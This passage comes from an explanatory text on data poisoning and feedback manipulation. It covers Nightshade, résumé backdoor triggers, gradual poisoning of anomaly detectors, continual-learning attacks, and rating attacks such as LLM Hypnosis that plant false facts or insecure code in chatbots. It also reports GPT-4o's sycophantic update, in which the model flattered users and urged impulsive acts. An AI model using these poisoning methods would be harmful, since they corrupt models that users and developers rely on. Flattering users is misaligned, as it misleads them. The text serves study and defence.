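If ordinary users' clicks caused the disparity, it is bias in honest data, which a feedback loop then reinforced. If the advertiser chose the texts by race, it is deliberate discrimination, and the system did not need to learn anything. If an organised group had clicked on arrest advertisements for black names to keep them on display, that would be feedback manipulation. The click records could look the same for biased clicking by ordinary users and for organised manipulation. To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence about the people who clicked, such as shared instructions, linked accounts or coordinated timing.

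A remedy doesn't always require that evidence. Sweeney proposed that Google measure the disparity as it delivers advertisements, and lower an advertisement's score in the auction for display space when the disparity grows too large. This would work whether the cause was the advertiser, the public or a group of trolls.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people who openly try to poison models say they are defending themselves. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Nightshade, a tool that artists can use on their pictures before putting them online. It can slightly alter a picture captioned "dog" so that people still see a dog but an image model's internal representation resembles that of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pairs begins to draw cats when users ask for dogs. In the researchers' tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, fewer than 100 altered pictures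 could corrupt a chosen prompt, and the damage spread to related concepts. They proposed the tool as a last defence against companies that collect pictures despite the owners' requests to opt out.

Nightshade meets every part of the definition of poisoning. The artists intend to change the model, they do it through the training data, and the pictures are not what the developer takes them to be, even though a human reviewer would find the captions correct.

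The "poison AI" movement of 2026 has broader aims. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the internet with misleading AI-generated material, and others who discuss uploading corrupted information in the hope that future models will learn from it. The article is good evidence of intent, but it reports no commercial model that the movement has damaged, and it notes that AI companies filter and review their data before training.

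Researchers have studied a more constructive version, in which workers or consumers coordinate their data to get something from a platform. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, modelled a group that plants a signal in its data, such as a hidden watermark in videos, and pairs it with a label it wants, such as "high quality". The group succeeds if the trained model gives that label to anything that carries the signal. *Performative Prediction* (2023) states their main result for an ideal learner, one that knows the exact mixture of data and always picks the most likely label:

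success rate ≥ 1 − u(1 − c)/c

c is the group's share of the training data, and u is the share of the remaining data that already carries the signal. The fraction compares the ordinary examples that carry the signal, u(1 − c), to the planted ones, c. The rarer the signal, the fewer ordinary examples contradict the planted ones.

Suppose 125 of 25,000 résumés belong to the group, so c is 0.5%. If one in 2,000 ordinary résumés also carries the signal, there are about 12 of them alongside the 125 planted ones, and the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 90%. If one in 100 carries it, there are about 249, and the formula guarantees nothing. If no ordinary résumé carries it, the formula implies that a single planted résumé would be enough, which is unrealistic because a real model can fail to learn from one example. Hardt and colleagues also analysed imperfect learners, and corrected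 that analysis in 2024.

The researchers tested the idea on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. A small language model had to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. In some of the training résumés, the researchers inserted an unusual dash after every 20th word and changed the label to a target skill. They then added the dash to all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted that skill. The manipulation worked consistently with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés altered.

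Workers usually can't change the labels, so the researchers also tried inserting the dash only into résumés that already had the target skill. They had to alter about 10% of those résumés, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill, before the model included the skill among its predictions, and even then it did not reliably rank the skill first. Longer training made the model easier to manipulate, because a better-trained model learns rare patterns more thoroughly.

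Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because people who coordinate are legitimately pursuing their own interests, but they acknowledge that it is technically related to data poisoning. In NIST's terms, the dash is a backdoor trigger. The formula doesn't depend on who the participants are or why they joined, so a fraudster with 125 fake accounts would get the same guarantee as 125 underpaid freelancers.

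### The case for and against

Consent is the strongest argument for Nightshade. Artists who never agreed to train a model have no obvious duty to supply it with good data, and an altered picture doesn't harm a developer who doesn't train on it. The argument is weaker for freelancers, who usually accept a platform's terms when they join. It also doesn't justify publishing false articles on the open web, which mislead readers directly, before any model learns from them.

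The freelancers' better argument is about bargaining power. A platform's algorithms can influence how much work they get, but none of them contributes enough training data to influence the algorithms alone. Coordinating gives them some power. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) treats this coordination as a form of data leverage, a broader category that also includes data strikes, in which people stop contributing data. A data strike isn't poisoning, because nobody adds or alters data.

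As with any union, some people will prefer to enjoy the benefits without taking part. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining makes sense when the extra benefit members get exceeds the cost of membership. Suppose complete success is worth 100 to each member, outsiders get half of whatever members get, and joining costs 20. A self-interested worker will then join only if the group is already achieving more than 40% of its goal, so the first members have to join before it is in their own interest. Members also take risks by changing their data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) argues that groups therefore need to estimate their effect before they act.

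The main objection is harm to third parties. If the dash works, an employer looking for a database administrator may hire someone who isn't one, and a qualified freelancer who has never heard of the campaign may lose the job. TechRadar's article puts more emphasis on the risk to hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A campaign against ChatGPT could therefore damage a small medical model more than ChatGPT itself. The article describes this as a risk but gives no example. Different groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) presents a first theory of how the groups' sizes and how closely their aims agree affect the results.

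Not every campaign has a victim, however. Hardt and colleagues also describe groups that use their data to make a model ignore a piece of information, such as a sensitive demographic characteristic. If the characteristic should never have counted, the manipulated model could be fairer than the one the company intended to build. A campaign is easier to justify the more its effects are confined to the company it opposes. Nightshade is therefore easier to justify than filling the web with falsehoods, although it also does some harm to people who use a damaged image generator.

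### Should the definition depend on who is right?

There is a good case for making the definition of poisoning depend on whether the manipulation is legitimate. "Poisoning", "attack" and "adversary" are accusations, and a company that calls its workers' campaign a security incident has an excuse to ban them without hearing their complaint. NIST's taxonomy defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform "against its intended objectives". Those objectives are normally the developer's, so workers who successfully resist an unfair ranking system have violated its integrity under this definition.

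The definition of poisoning used here has three factual conditions: people meant to change the model, they did it through training data, and the data were not what the developer took them for. Someone can meet all three and still be justified. If the definition depended on whether the act was just, engineers would have to settle a dispute about pay or copyright before they could say whether a dataset contained poisoned examples, and two engineers with different politics could classify the same résumé differently.

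If the freelancing platform discovers the dash, it has a good reason to remove it from the training data, because employers rely on the model's predictions about skills. Whether the platform should punish the workers and whether they were right about their pay are separate questions.

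## What changes when a model is poisoned over many retraining rounds

Each retraining round gives a manipulator another chance to influence the model, and between rounds they can query the latest version to see how well the last attempt worked. They can also split a large change into small steps. Developers often judge new data by how well they fit the current model, which has already been trained on the earlier steps, so the next step may not look unusual.

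### A detector that moves with its data

An anomaly detector for network traffic is the simplest system with this weakness. It learns what normal requests look like and blocks anything too different. Each request becomes a point x, and the detector keeps a running mean c of the points it has accepted. If x lies within a distance r of c, the detector accepts it and updates the mean:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

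With n fixed at 1,000, this is online learning with a constant step size, so old points gradually fade.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies far outside the circle. The attacker knows c and can send new points but can't alter old ones. The best point to send lies on the edge of the circle, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves by r/n. The circle moves with the centre, so the next point can lie r/n further out. If every accepted point is the attacker's, 5,000 points move the centre by 5r, although each point was within the detector's limit when it was sent.

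A detector that remembers everything is much harder to move, because n grows with every arrival and each new point counts for less. If it starts with n points, the shift after m attack points is

r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + m) ≈ r · ln(1 + m/n)

With 1,000 initial points, a shift of 5r takes 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1), or about 147,400 points, almost 30 times as many as with the fixed memory.

Nelson and Joseph analysed the detector with unlimited memory in 2006. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov credit them with discovering that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov also gave their own proof of the logarithmic formula and derived the linear one for a detector with fixed memory. They thought fixed memory was more realistic because a detector that never discards old data can't adapt to legitimate changes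 in traffic.

They also considered a sliding window that drops its oldest point whenever a new one arrives, and called it essentially equivalent to the fixed-step rule. The shift grows linearly in both cases, but the sliding window's centre moves faster. The points that leave the window lie behind the centre, so replacing one with a point on the leading edge moves the mean by more than r/n. With a window of 1,000 points, the centre moves 2r for every 1,000 attack points in the long run, and a shift of 5r takes about 2,700 points, compared with 5,000 under the fixed-step rule.

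### How honest traffic limits the shift

Few attackers can supply all of a detector's data. Let ν be the attacker's share of arriving points, and assume for now that the detector accepts every honest point. Honest points average out at the original centre, so they pull the mean back. If the centre has moved a distance D, the next arrival moves it on average by

[νr − (1 − ν)D]/n

The two terms balance when D = r · ν/(1 − ν), and the centre settles there. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.11r, and one with 50% can move it by r. Moving it by 5r would take 83% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov proved that the average shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts.

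The memory size n does not appear in the limit. It affects only how quickly the centre gets there, and how quickly it returns once the attack stops. With a fixed memory, the shift after m arrivals is the limit multiplied by 1 − e^(−(1 − ν)m/n). If the detector keeps everything, the multiplier is 1 − (1 + m/n)^(−(1 − ν)), which approaches 1 much more slowly. Starting from 1,000 honest points, the two designs compare as follows:

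| | Fixed memory | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| Attack points needed for a shift of 5r, with no honest traffic | 5,000 | 147,400 |
| Arrivals before an attacker with 10% of traffic gets 90% of the way to the limit | 2,600 | 11,900 |
| Honest arrivals needed to halve the shift after that attack stops | 693 | 12,900 |

Forgetting older training data helps a model recover from an attack that has ended, but it also means a continuing attack takes less effort. A developer who shortens the model's memory to recover from one manipulator therefore makes the model easier for the next one to shift. Keeping all the data slows the damage from an attack, the recovery from it, and the model's response to real changes.

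### When the detector rejects honest points

The limit depends on the detector accepting every honest point. As the circle moves, it excludes honest points on the far side, which would have pulled the centre back the most.

For example, suppose honest points are spread evenly along a line from −r to r. Once the centre has moved to D, the detector rejects every honest point below D − r. The average pull from honest traffic falls from (1 − ν)D to

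(1 − ν) · (D/2) · (1 − D/2r)

This expression is at most (1 − ν)r/4, while the attacker's push remains νr. With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can now move the centre by about 0.25r instead of 0.11r. Above 20%, the push always exceeds the pull, so the centre keeps moving and the detector eventually rejects all honest traffic.

Kloft and Laskov proposed an automatic cut-off. If the detector begins to reject more than a fraction α of honest points, it stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. The average shift is then at most

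r · [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 10% and α at 0.5%, this comes to 0.117r, close to the original limit. To use the cut-off, an operator has to know how many of the rejected points were honest. The researchers measured this on requests they knew to be harmless. For live systems, they suggested holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate the rate with confidence.

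A test of the theory used 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 malicious ones of 20 kinds. When the attacker controlled all incoming data, replacing at most 35% of the detector's 250 training points was enough to get a malicious request accepted. The malicious requests were only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the circle, so the attacker had to move it much less than the 5r in the toy example.

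The formula predicted that an attacker with partial control would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the malicious request, and that 10% would be enough for five of the 20 kinds. The researchers simulated the attack for one request predicted to need 15.2%. It failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, which is a close match, though one test is limited evidence. Kloft and Laskov thought such shares could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. On a site with little traffic, the same percentages mean far fewer requests.

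### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley and Intel had already tried gradual poisoning on real traffic data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 main nodes. The data gave the average traffic on each of 54 links for every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements per link each week.

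The attacked monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions capture most of the variation. The monitor raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from the pattern these directions describe. An attacker who controls one node can send meaningless traffic, called chaff, along the route they intend to flood later. If the amount of chaff varies a lot, PCA treats variation along that route as normal.

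On clean data the monitor missed 4% of the simulated floods. In the one-week version of the attack, the researchers added chaff during the week before the flood:

| Extra traffic on the links of the poisoned route | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average | 8% |
| 10% on average | 24% |

They also tested "Boiling Frog" strategies, which increase the chaff slowly over several weeks. When the volume rose by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection. If the increases compound, traffic ends up about 16% above its starting level, so the comparison with the one-week attack does not isolate the effect of spreading the increase over several weeks. It does show that an attacker can do better than the 10% attack without increasing traffic by as much as 10% in any week.

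Using more principal components did not protect the monitor. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues returned to the same type of detector and developed a defence. The experiments used recorded traffic and assumed an attacker who had already taken over part of the network, but they were an early test of the danger of retraining on recent data.

### Measuring an attack by its dates

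Defences against poisoning usually assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. That is a weak assumption when one person can open many accounts or publish any number of pages. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed measuring time instead, because an attacker can produce more data cheaply but can't go back and start earlier. They defined two quantities:

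- **Earliness** is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- **Duration** is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

If an attacker plants headlines in March, April and May, and the developer stops collecting data in December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three, counting the months at both ends. Both measures require reliable timestamps, so the attacker can choose when to submit something but must not be able to backdate it. A developer who doesn't trust the date on a web page can use the day they first saw the page.

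Wang and Feizi built a simple defence on these measures. Each month the developer trains a new classifier on that month's data alone, and the latest 24 classifiers vote on every input. If all 24 agree on a headline's category, an attacker who started 11 months ago could have corrupted at most 11 of them, so the other 13 still outvote those 11, however many headlines the attacker planted. The guarantee is weaker when the vote is closer or when each classifier is trained on more than one month of data. With 12 months each, a single poisoned month can eventually affect 12 of the 24.

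The researchers tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, updating the system monthly as a news site might. For a sizeable share of the headlines, they could prove that no attack that started at most 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted at most 6 to 9 months, would change the system's answer. They calculated these guarantees on clean data and did not need to simulate attacks. The best single classifier sorted headlines into 41 categories with 54% accuracy, and the method's accuracy was only slightly lower.

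The defence avoids part of the trade-off between memory and forgetting, because it keeps two years of evidence but gives each month only one vote. It works only if the classifiers are separate. A model that developers fine-tune from its previous version carries the effects of every earlier round, so it has no separate clean votes to outweigh the poisoned ones. Even in the experiment, all the classifiers used the same pretrained language model to process the headlines, and the guarantee does not cover poison in that shared component. A manipulator who keeps going for more than a year can also control most of the votes.

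### One bad round in continual learning

When a neural network learns one batch of data after another, training on new data can also erase what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the study of how to prevent it, often without keeping the old data. Researchers in the field call each batch a task.

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for a single task, can't see the model, and knows nothing about the tasks before or after. The attacker applies ordinary image distortions such as blur and leaves the labels correct. In one version, the attacker distorts images from only half of the task's categories, so that the model learns to recognise the distortion rather than the objects.

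In one experiment, researchers divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, into five tasks of two categories each. When they trained a model on all the pictures together, distorting two categories did not harm its performance on the other eight. When they trained a model on one task at a time, distorting the same two categories, which formed one task, made it worse at categories from both earlier and later tasks. Clean examples of the other categories keep correcting the model during joint training, whereas sequential training includes a whole round of distorted pictures.

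A manipulator's share of the data in one retraining round can matter more than their share of all the data. Someone who supplies 2% of a company's data over a year could supply all the data in one small update. Many standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, so they would fail in that update.

### Which attacks average out

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when a model can still converge on the right answer as the number of tasks T grows. Their theory covers methods that regularise each update by penalising movement away from the previous model:

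wₜ = argmin [ L(w; Dₜ) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²_H ]

L is the loss on the new data Dₜ, and the matrix H sets how strongly the model resists movement in each direction. The attacker knows the current model and dataset. The result depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each change is, and whether the changes have a consistent direction:

| Poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Consistent direction? | Can the model be sure to converge? |
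|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share of T | Limited | Yes | No |
| A constant share of T | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, with their detection method |
| A constant share of T | Limited | No | Yes |

"Limited" means that the attacker's budget for one task grows more slowly than T.

A simple average shows why the direction of manipulation matters. Suppose a site estimates a restaurant's rating by averaging many rounds of data, and a manipulator raises the figure by one star in 10% of the rounds. The estimate stays 0.1 stars too high however many rounds the site collects. If the manipulator instead raises the figure in half of those rounds and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the errors cancel out over time. If the manipulator raises the figure in only ten rounds, the error after T rounds is 10/T stars, which shrinks towards zero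 as T grows. A single enormous change could still ruin the average, so the site needs to detect rare attacks if their size is unlimited.

Hu and Duan's detection method compares a model's last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier training. If the resulting score is unusually high, the developer discards both updates and restores the version that preceded them. The researchers divided each of two image collections into 100 tasks, poisoned ten at random, and detected all ten in each collection. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. They also found that test accuracy could look stable during an attack that the score clearly revealed.

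Keeping a stock of old examples had mixed results. iCaRL, a method that does this, withstood the ten consistent attacks better than a standard regularised method without the detector, but it did much worse than the regularised methods under frequent, directionless noise.

The negative results are worst cases. For some problems, no method of this kind can guarantee convergence, but this doesn't establish whether an ordinary attack would succeed. The positive results also need strong assumptions. The proof for the detection method assumes a linear model, an attacker who changes only the labels, and a correct answer that stays the same from task to task. The experiments extend to a neural network, but with ten attacks in 100 tasks, we can't tell whether the number of attacks is fixed or stays at 10% as tasks are added. The theory's conclusions are opposite in those two cases.

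### Real drift and manufactured drift

Developers retrain models continuously because the world changes, so it is a serious assumption that the correct answer stays the same. Ignoring drift can greatly reduce accuracy. In Wang and Feizi's headline data, a classifier trained on the latest month correctly identified 59% of world news headlines, while one trained on the latest 12 months identified only 26%, despite having more data.

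A system that follows real drift can also follow manufactured drift. When a website introduces a new login form, an unfamiliar kind of request might grow from 1% to 30% of its traffic over two months. An attacker could send the same requests at the same rate. If the detector's only input is the requests, the data are identical in both cases, so any rule that blocks the manufactured change 90% of the time will also block the real change 90% of the time. Hu and Duan give a similar reason for their negative result on frequent attacks with a consistent direction, which they say become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate shifts.

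Comparing the model to an older version helps detect slow attacks, but does not show whether an attack caused the change. If the centre of the toy detector moves by 0.01r a week, a weekly comparison will show almost nothing, while a comparison with last year's version will show a shift of about 0.5r. The developer then knows that traffic has changed a lot, but gradual growth in honest use could have caused the same shift.

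The defences described above can also confuse real drift with poisoning. Real drift makes a detector reject more honest points, so it can trigger Kloft and Laskov's cut-off and stop the detector from learning just when it needs to adapt. An attacker who wants an outdated detector could try to trigger the cut-off. Pawlak and colleagues also proposed rolling back suspicious tasks. They set the threshold for suspicion by measuring how much the model's internal responses change during one early task that they assume is clean. A later task could exceed that threshold because somebody poisoned it or because its content is new.

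Manipulators can rarely imitate real drift perfectly. They may control too little of the data, and the direction in which they need to push the model can look odd beside other changes happening at the same time. But even a better statistical test can detect manipulation only if it differs from real drift in the data. When it doesn't, the developer needs evidence from outside the data stream. For example, a website's engineers can check whether they launched a new login form when login behavior changes, but the developers of a recommendation system have no such record to check when users' tastes appear to change.

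## Manipulating clicks, ratings and votes that train a model

Developers of a recommendation system learn what users want mainly from clicks, ratings and votes, and they often train the model on the same signals. Someone who falsifies these signals can therefore change the model and distort the developers' main evidence of whether users are satisfied.

### Why feedback is an exposed channel

A company can train its paid annotators, compare their answers and stop hiring the careless ones, but most feedback comes from strangers. Anyone with an account can give a thumbs-up with almost no effort. Ratings also go directly into the training objective, so they set the direction in which training pushes the model, whereas someone who plants a web page can only hope that training on it will have the intended effect.

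Honest feedback is scarce, so each false signal has more influence on training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. At that rate, a manipulator who received 0.01% of a service's replies and put a heart on every one would supply about 9% of all the hearts.

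Han and colleagues used the hearts to train a reward model, which predicts how likely a reply is to receive a heart. They then used its predictions as rewards when training the chatbot. To give the reward model enough hearts to learn from, they raised the share of hearts to 10% of a million examples, which gave more weight to both honest and dishonest hearts. They called user feedback "occasionally adversarial" but did little filtering, and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract harmful preferences.

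Feedback can also go wrong without a manipulator. Users may sincerely approve of answers that are false or bad for them, or the model may learn behaviour that scores well only because the developers' measure of success is flawed. Neither is feedback manipulation, which requires somebody to falsify the signal on purpose. Removing fake accounts therefore won't stop a model from flattering users whose approval is sincere.

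### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Google describes Gmail's spam filter as machine learning "powered by user feedback". According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, the company receives a copy of each email that users report and may analyse it.

Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They were trying to shift the boundary the filter had learned between good mail and bad, a technique he called model skewing. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

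The scoring formula in SpamBayes roughly shows how this could work, although Gmail's filter is far more complicated. Suppose the name of a product that a spammer advertises appears in 100 of 5,000 spam emails and in no legitimate ones, so its score is 1. If the spammer's accounts mark 100 more copies of the advertisement as "not spam", the filter counts them as legitimate mail and the score falls to about 0.5. With 300 copies, it falls to 0.26. This attack relies on false labels, unlike the dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues, in which every attack email had the correct label.

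Bursztein's account is good evidence that people attack deployed models in this way, because he is a first-hand source and few honest users would have a reason to report masses of spam as legitimate. It does not show that the attacks work, since he did not say whether any of the four campaigns let more spam through and gave no figures for the number of reports or accounts. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier would not necessarily have changed where an email ended up.

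Bursztein also described the reverse attack, in which people use complaints and bad ratings against legitimate content. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. This is data poisoning only if the stores train a model on the ratings, but the same campaign would work against a model that learned from them. Bursztein warned against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback is behind it, because Google had seen many cases of attackers promoting other people's content to cover their tracks or get innocent users punished.

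### Steering a recommender through other people's likes

A manipulator may not need to fake any reactions. *The Like Trap*, a paper from September 2026, studies recommenders that choose posts by similarity. The attacker publishes posts designed in five stages, and the victims' own likes lead them from the early stages to the later ones. The victims were AI agents running on models such as GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that.

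The process resembles the attack on the toy anomaly detector, where each accepted point moved the circle and made a more distant point acceptable. It is a borderline case of feedback manipulation, because the likes are genuine and the attacker controls only the posts available to like. The experiment is also weak evidence of how people would behave, since their tastes may be less predictable than those of an AI agent that likes posts on request.

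### Approving what the model was led to write

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around an apparent limit on manipulating a chatbot through its ratings. A chatbot's users rate text that the model wrote, unlike people who report an email to Gmail, who label text that another person wrote. Chatbot users can therefore reward only answers that the model already gives, which seems to limit what a manipulator can teach it.

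The attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and rate the replies. They write prompts that lead the model to produce a false statement on some occasions and a true one on others, then upvote the false statements and downvote the true ones. If the company later trains on those ratings, the model can become more likely to make the false statement, even when another user asks a plain question.

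Most of the experiments used a preference-tuning method called KTO, which learns from single ratings. For one rated reply, the loss is

1 − σ(fβ(r − z))

where f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The term r is the logarithm of the reply's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and z measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have moved overall. The constant β controls how sensitive the loss is to these changes, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. After an upvote, training reduces the loss by making the reply more likely. After a downvote, it makes the reply less likely. The attacker chooses f with a click.

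The attack works best when the prompt leaves the model undecided. Consider a toy model that can write only two sentences, a false one with probability p and a true one with probability 1 − p. An upvote for the false sentence raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because a sentence that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. But the attacker can cast that vote only when the false sentence appears, which happens with probability p. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to

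p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so Hillel and colleagues aimed for prompts that made the two answers about equally likely. In their tests, the false answer appeared in 43% of replies from GPT-5, 47% from Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% from Zephyr-7B. The last two are openly available models with about seven billion parameters.

The researchers then built training sets that simulated an attacker's feedback mixed with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They tried to plant facts about invented animals, false financial news, and a habit of writing code that skips a check on a website's security certificate. To test the result, they either made the model choose between two answers or let it answer freely. The main results with KTO were:

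| False behaviour | Poisoned examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 51%, up from 5% |
| The same, with the test question included in the attacker's prompts | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean examples | Choice of two answers | 73%, up from 34% |
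| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Free answer | 60% |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Free answer | 16% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for a loss of general ability would probably have released the poisoned version.

The fourth row is the most worrying for companies that count on honest users to outvote a manipulator. The poisoned examples made up only about 1% of the data, yet the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, and cite similar evidence about other kinds of poisoned training data. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while most clean feedback concerns something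 else and does not counteract them.

If only five of the 10,000 clean examples concerned the company in a false news story, the manipulator would supply 100 of the 105 examples on that subject, or 95%. On a subject that thousands of honest users ask about and rate every day, honest ratings would far outnumber the same 100 votes. The experiment did not test that situation.

### How far the result carries

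Making the model choose between two answers exaggerates the danger. A model picking at random would choose the false answer half the time, so the 51% result means the attack made a model that had nearly always rejected the claim no better than guessing. That is a large change, but few people ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements.

When the model could answer freely, the attack mostly failed to plant facts. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% poisoned, and the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. To reach even the 16% in the last row, a manipulator had to supply half of all the feedback. The researchers suggest that more poisoned feedback would close the gap, but they describe the 16% experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't show how much more would be needed.

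When the researchers put plain questions and false answers directly into the preference-tuning data, which an ordinary user could not do, the model gave the false answer in 93% of free responses. The difficulty therefore seems to be getting the model to apply what it learns from the attacker's contrived prompts to ordinary questions.

Insecure code is the exception, since the model wrote it in 60% of free answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write the program both safely and unsafely, so the ratings only had to make the unsafe version more likely. If they are right, feedback manipulation threatens a model's habits more than its factual knowledge. But the experiment covers only one habit, so the explanation needs more tests.

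The training method also matters. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, the paper reports 11% for choosing the false answer and 5% for giving it freely. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model. The 11% is much lower than the 51% and 65% for KTO, though the researchers call the effects "comparable".

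One possible reason is that DPO rewards a relative gain. Its loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ belongs to the preferred reply and r₂ to the rejected one. Suppose training raises the probability of a false answer from 0.1% to 0.2% and lowers that of the true answer from 40% to 20%. The false answer has gained a factor of four on the true one, and the loss has fallen, but the model still hardly ever gives the false answer.

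*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives the same explanation for a similar result. In that experiment, 10% of the preference pairs favoured replies that expressed a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The trained model learned to prefer those replies when comparing them with alternatives, but this preference carried over only partly to what it wrote. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the broader point that a preference label affects a trained model less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward does.

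A more capable attacker can do better against DPO. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success rates on two models that process both images and text, with only 2% of the preference pairs poisoned. The attacker creates many candidate pairs, scores each by how far it should shift the initial model's preferences, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Someone who only rates a chatbot's replies can't write both halves of a pair or calculate those scores, so the result is more relevant to a company that downloads a preference dataset from strangers than to one that collects votes from its own users.

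*LLM Hypnosis* did not test a commercial training pipeline. Hillel and colleagues mostly trained one small model for a single round on feedback logs they had constructed, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards the study could not evaluate. Even a simple limit on each user's influence would make it harder to collect 100 coordinated votes from one account. But a continuously retrained model would give an attacker many more rounds, and the experiments did not test what happens when poisoned feedback accumulates.

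*LLM Hypnosis* and the papers from 2026 provide experiments and theory, but no documented case of an outsider using false feedback to change a deployed model. Bursztein's 2018 article is still better evidence of what attackers do in practice. Companies have little incentive to disclose successful attacks on their own products, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

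### When honest users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that user feedback can damage a model even when nobody appears to have falsified it. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

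A toy example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the training system scores an honest reply and a flattering one as follows, and combines the two scores in a weighted average:

| | Main reward | User rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

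In this example, training favours flattery once the ratings have more than about 29% of the weight, even though every user gave an honest opinion and the main reward is still higher for the honest reply.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. That response was not an independent check, because it measured the same approval that training had just increased.

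Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. The full return to the previous version took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem.

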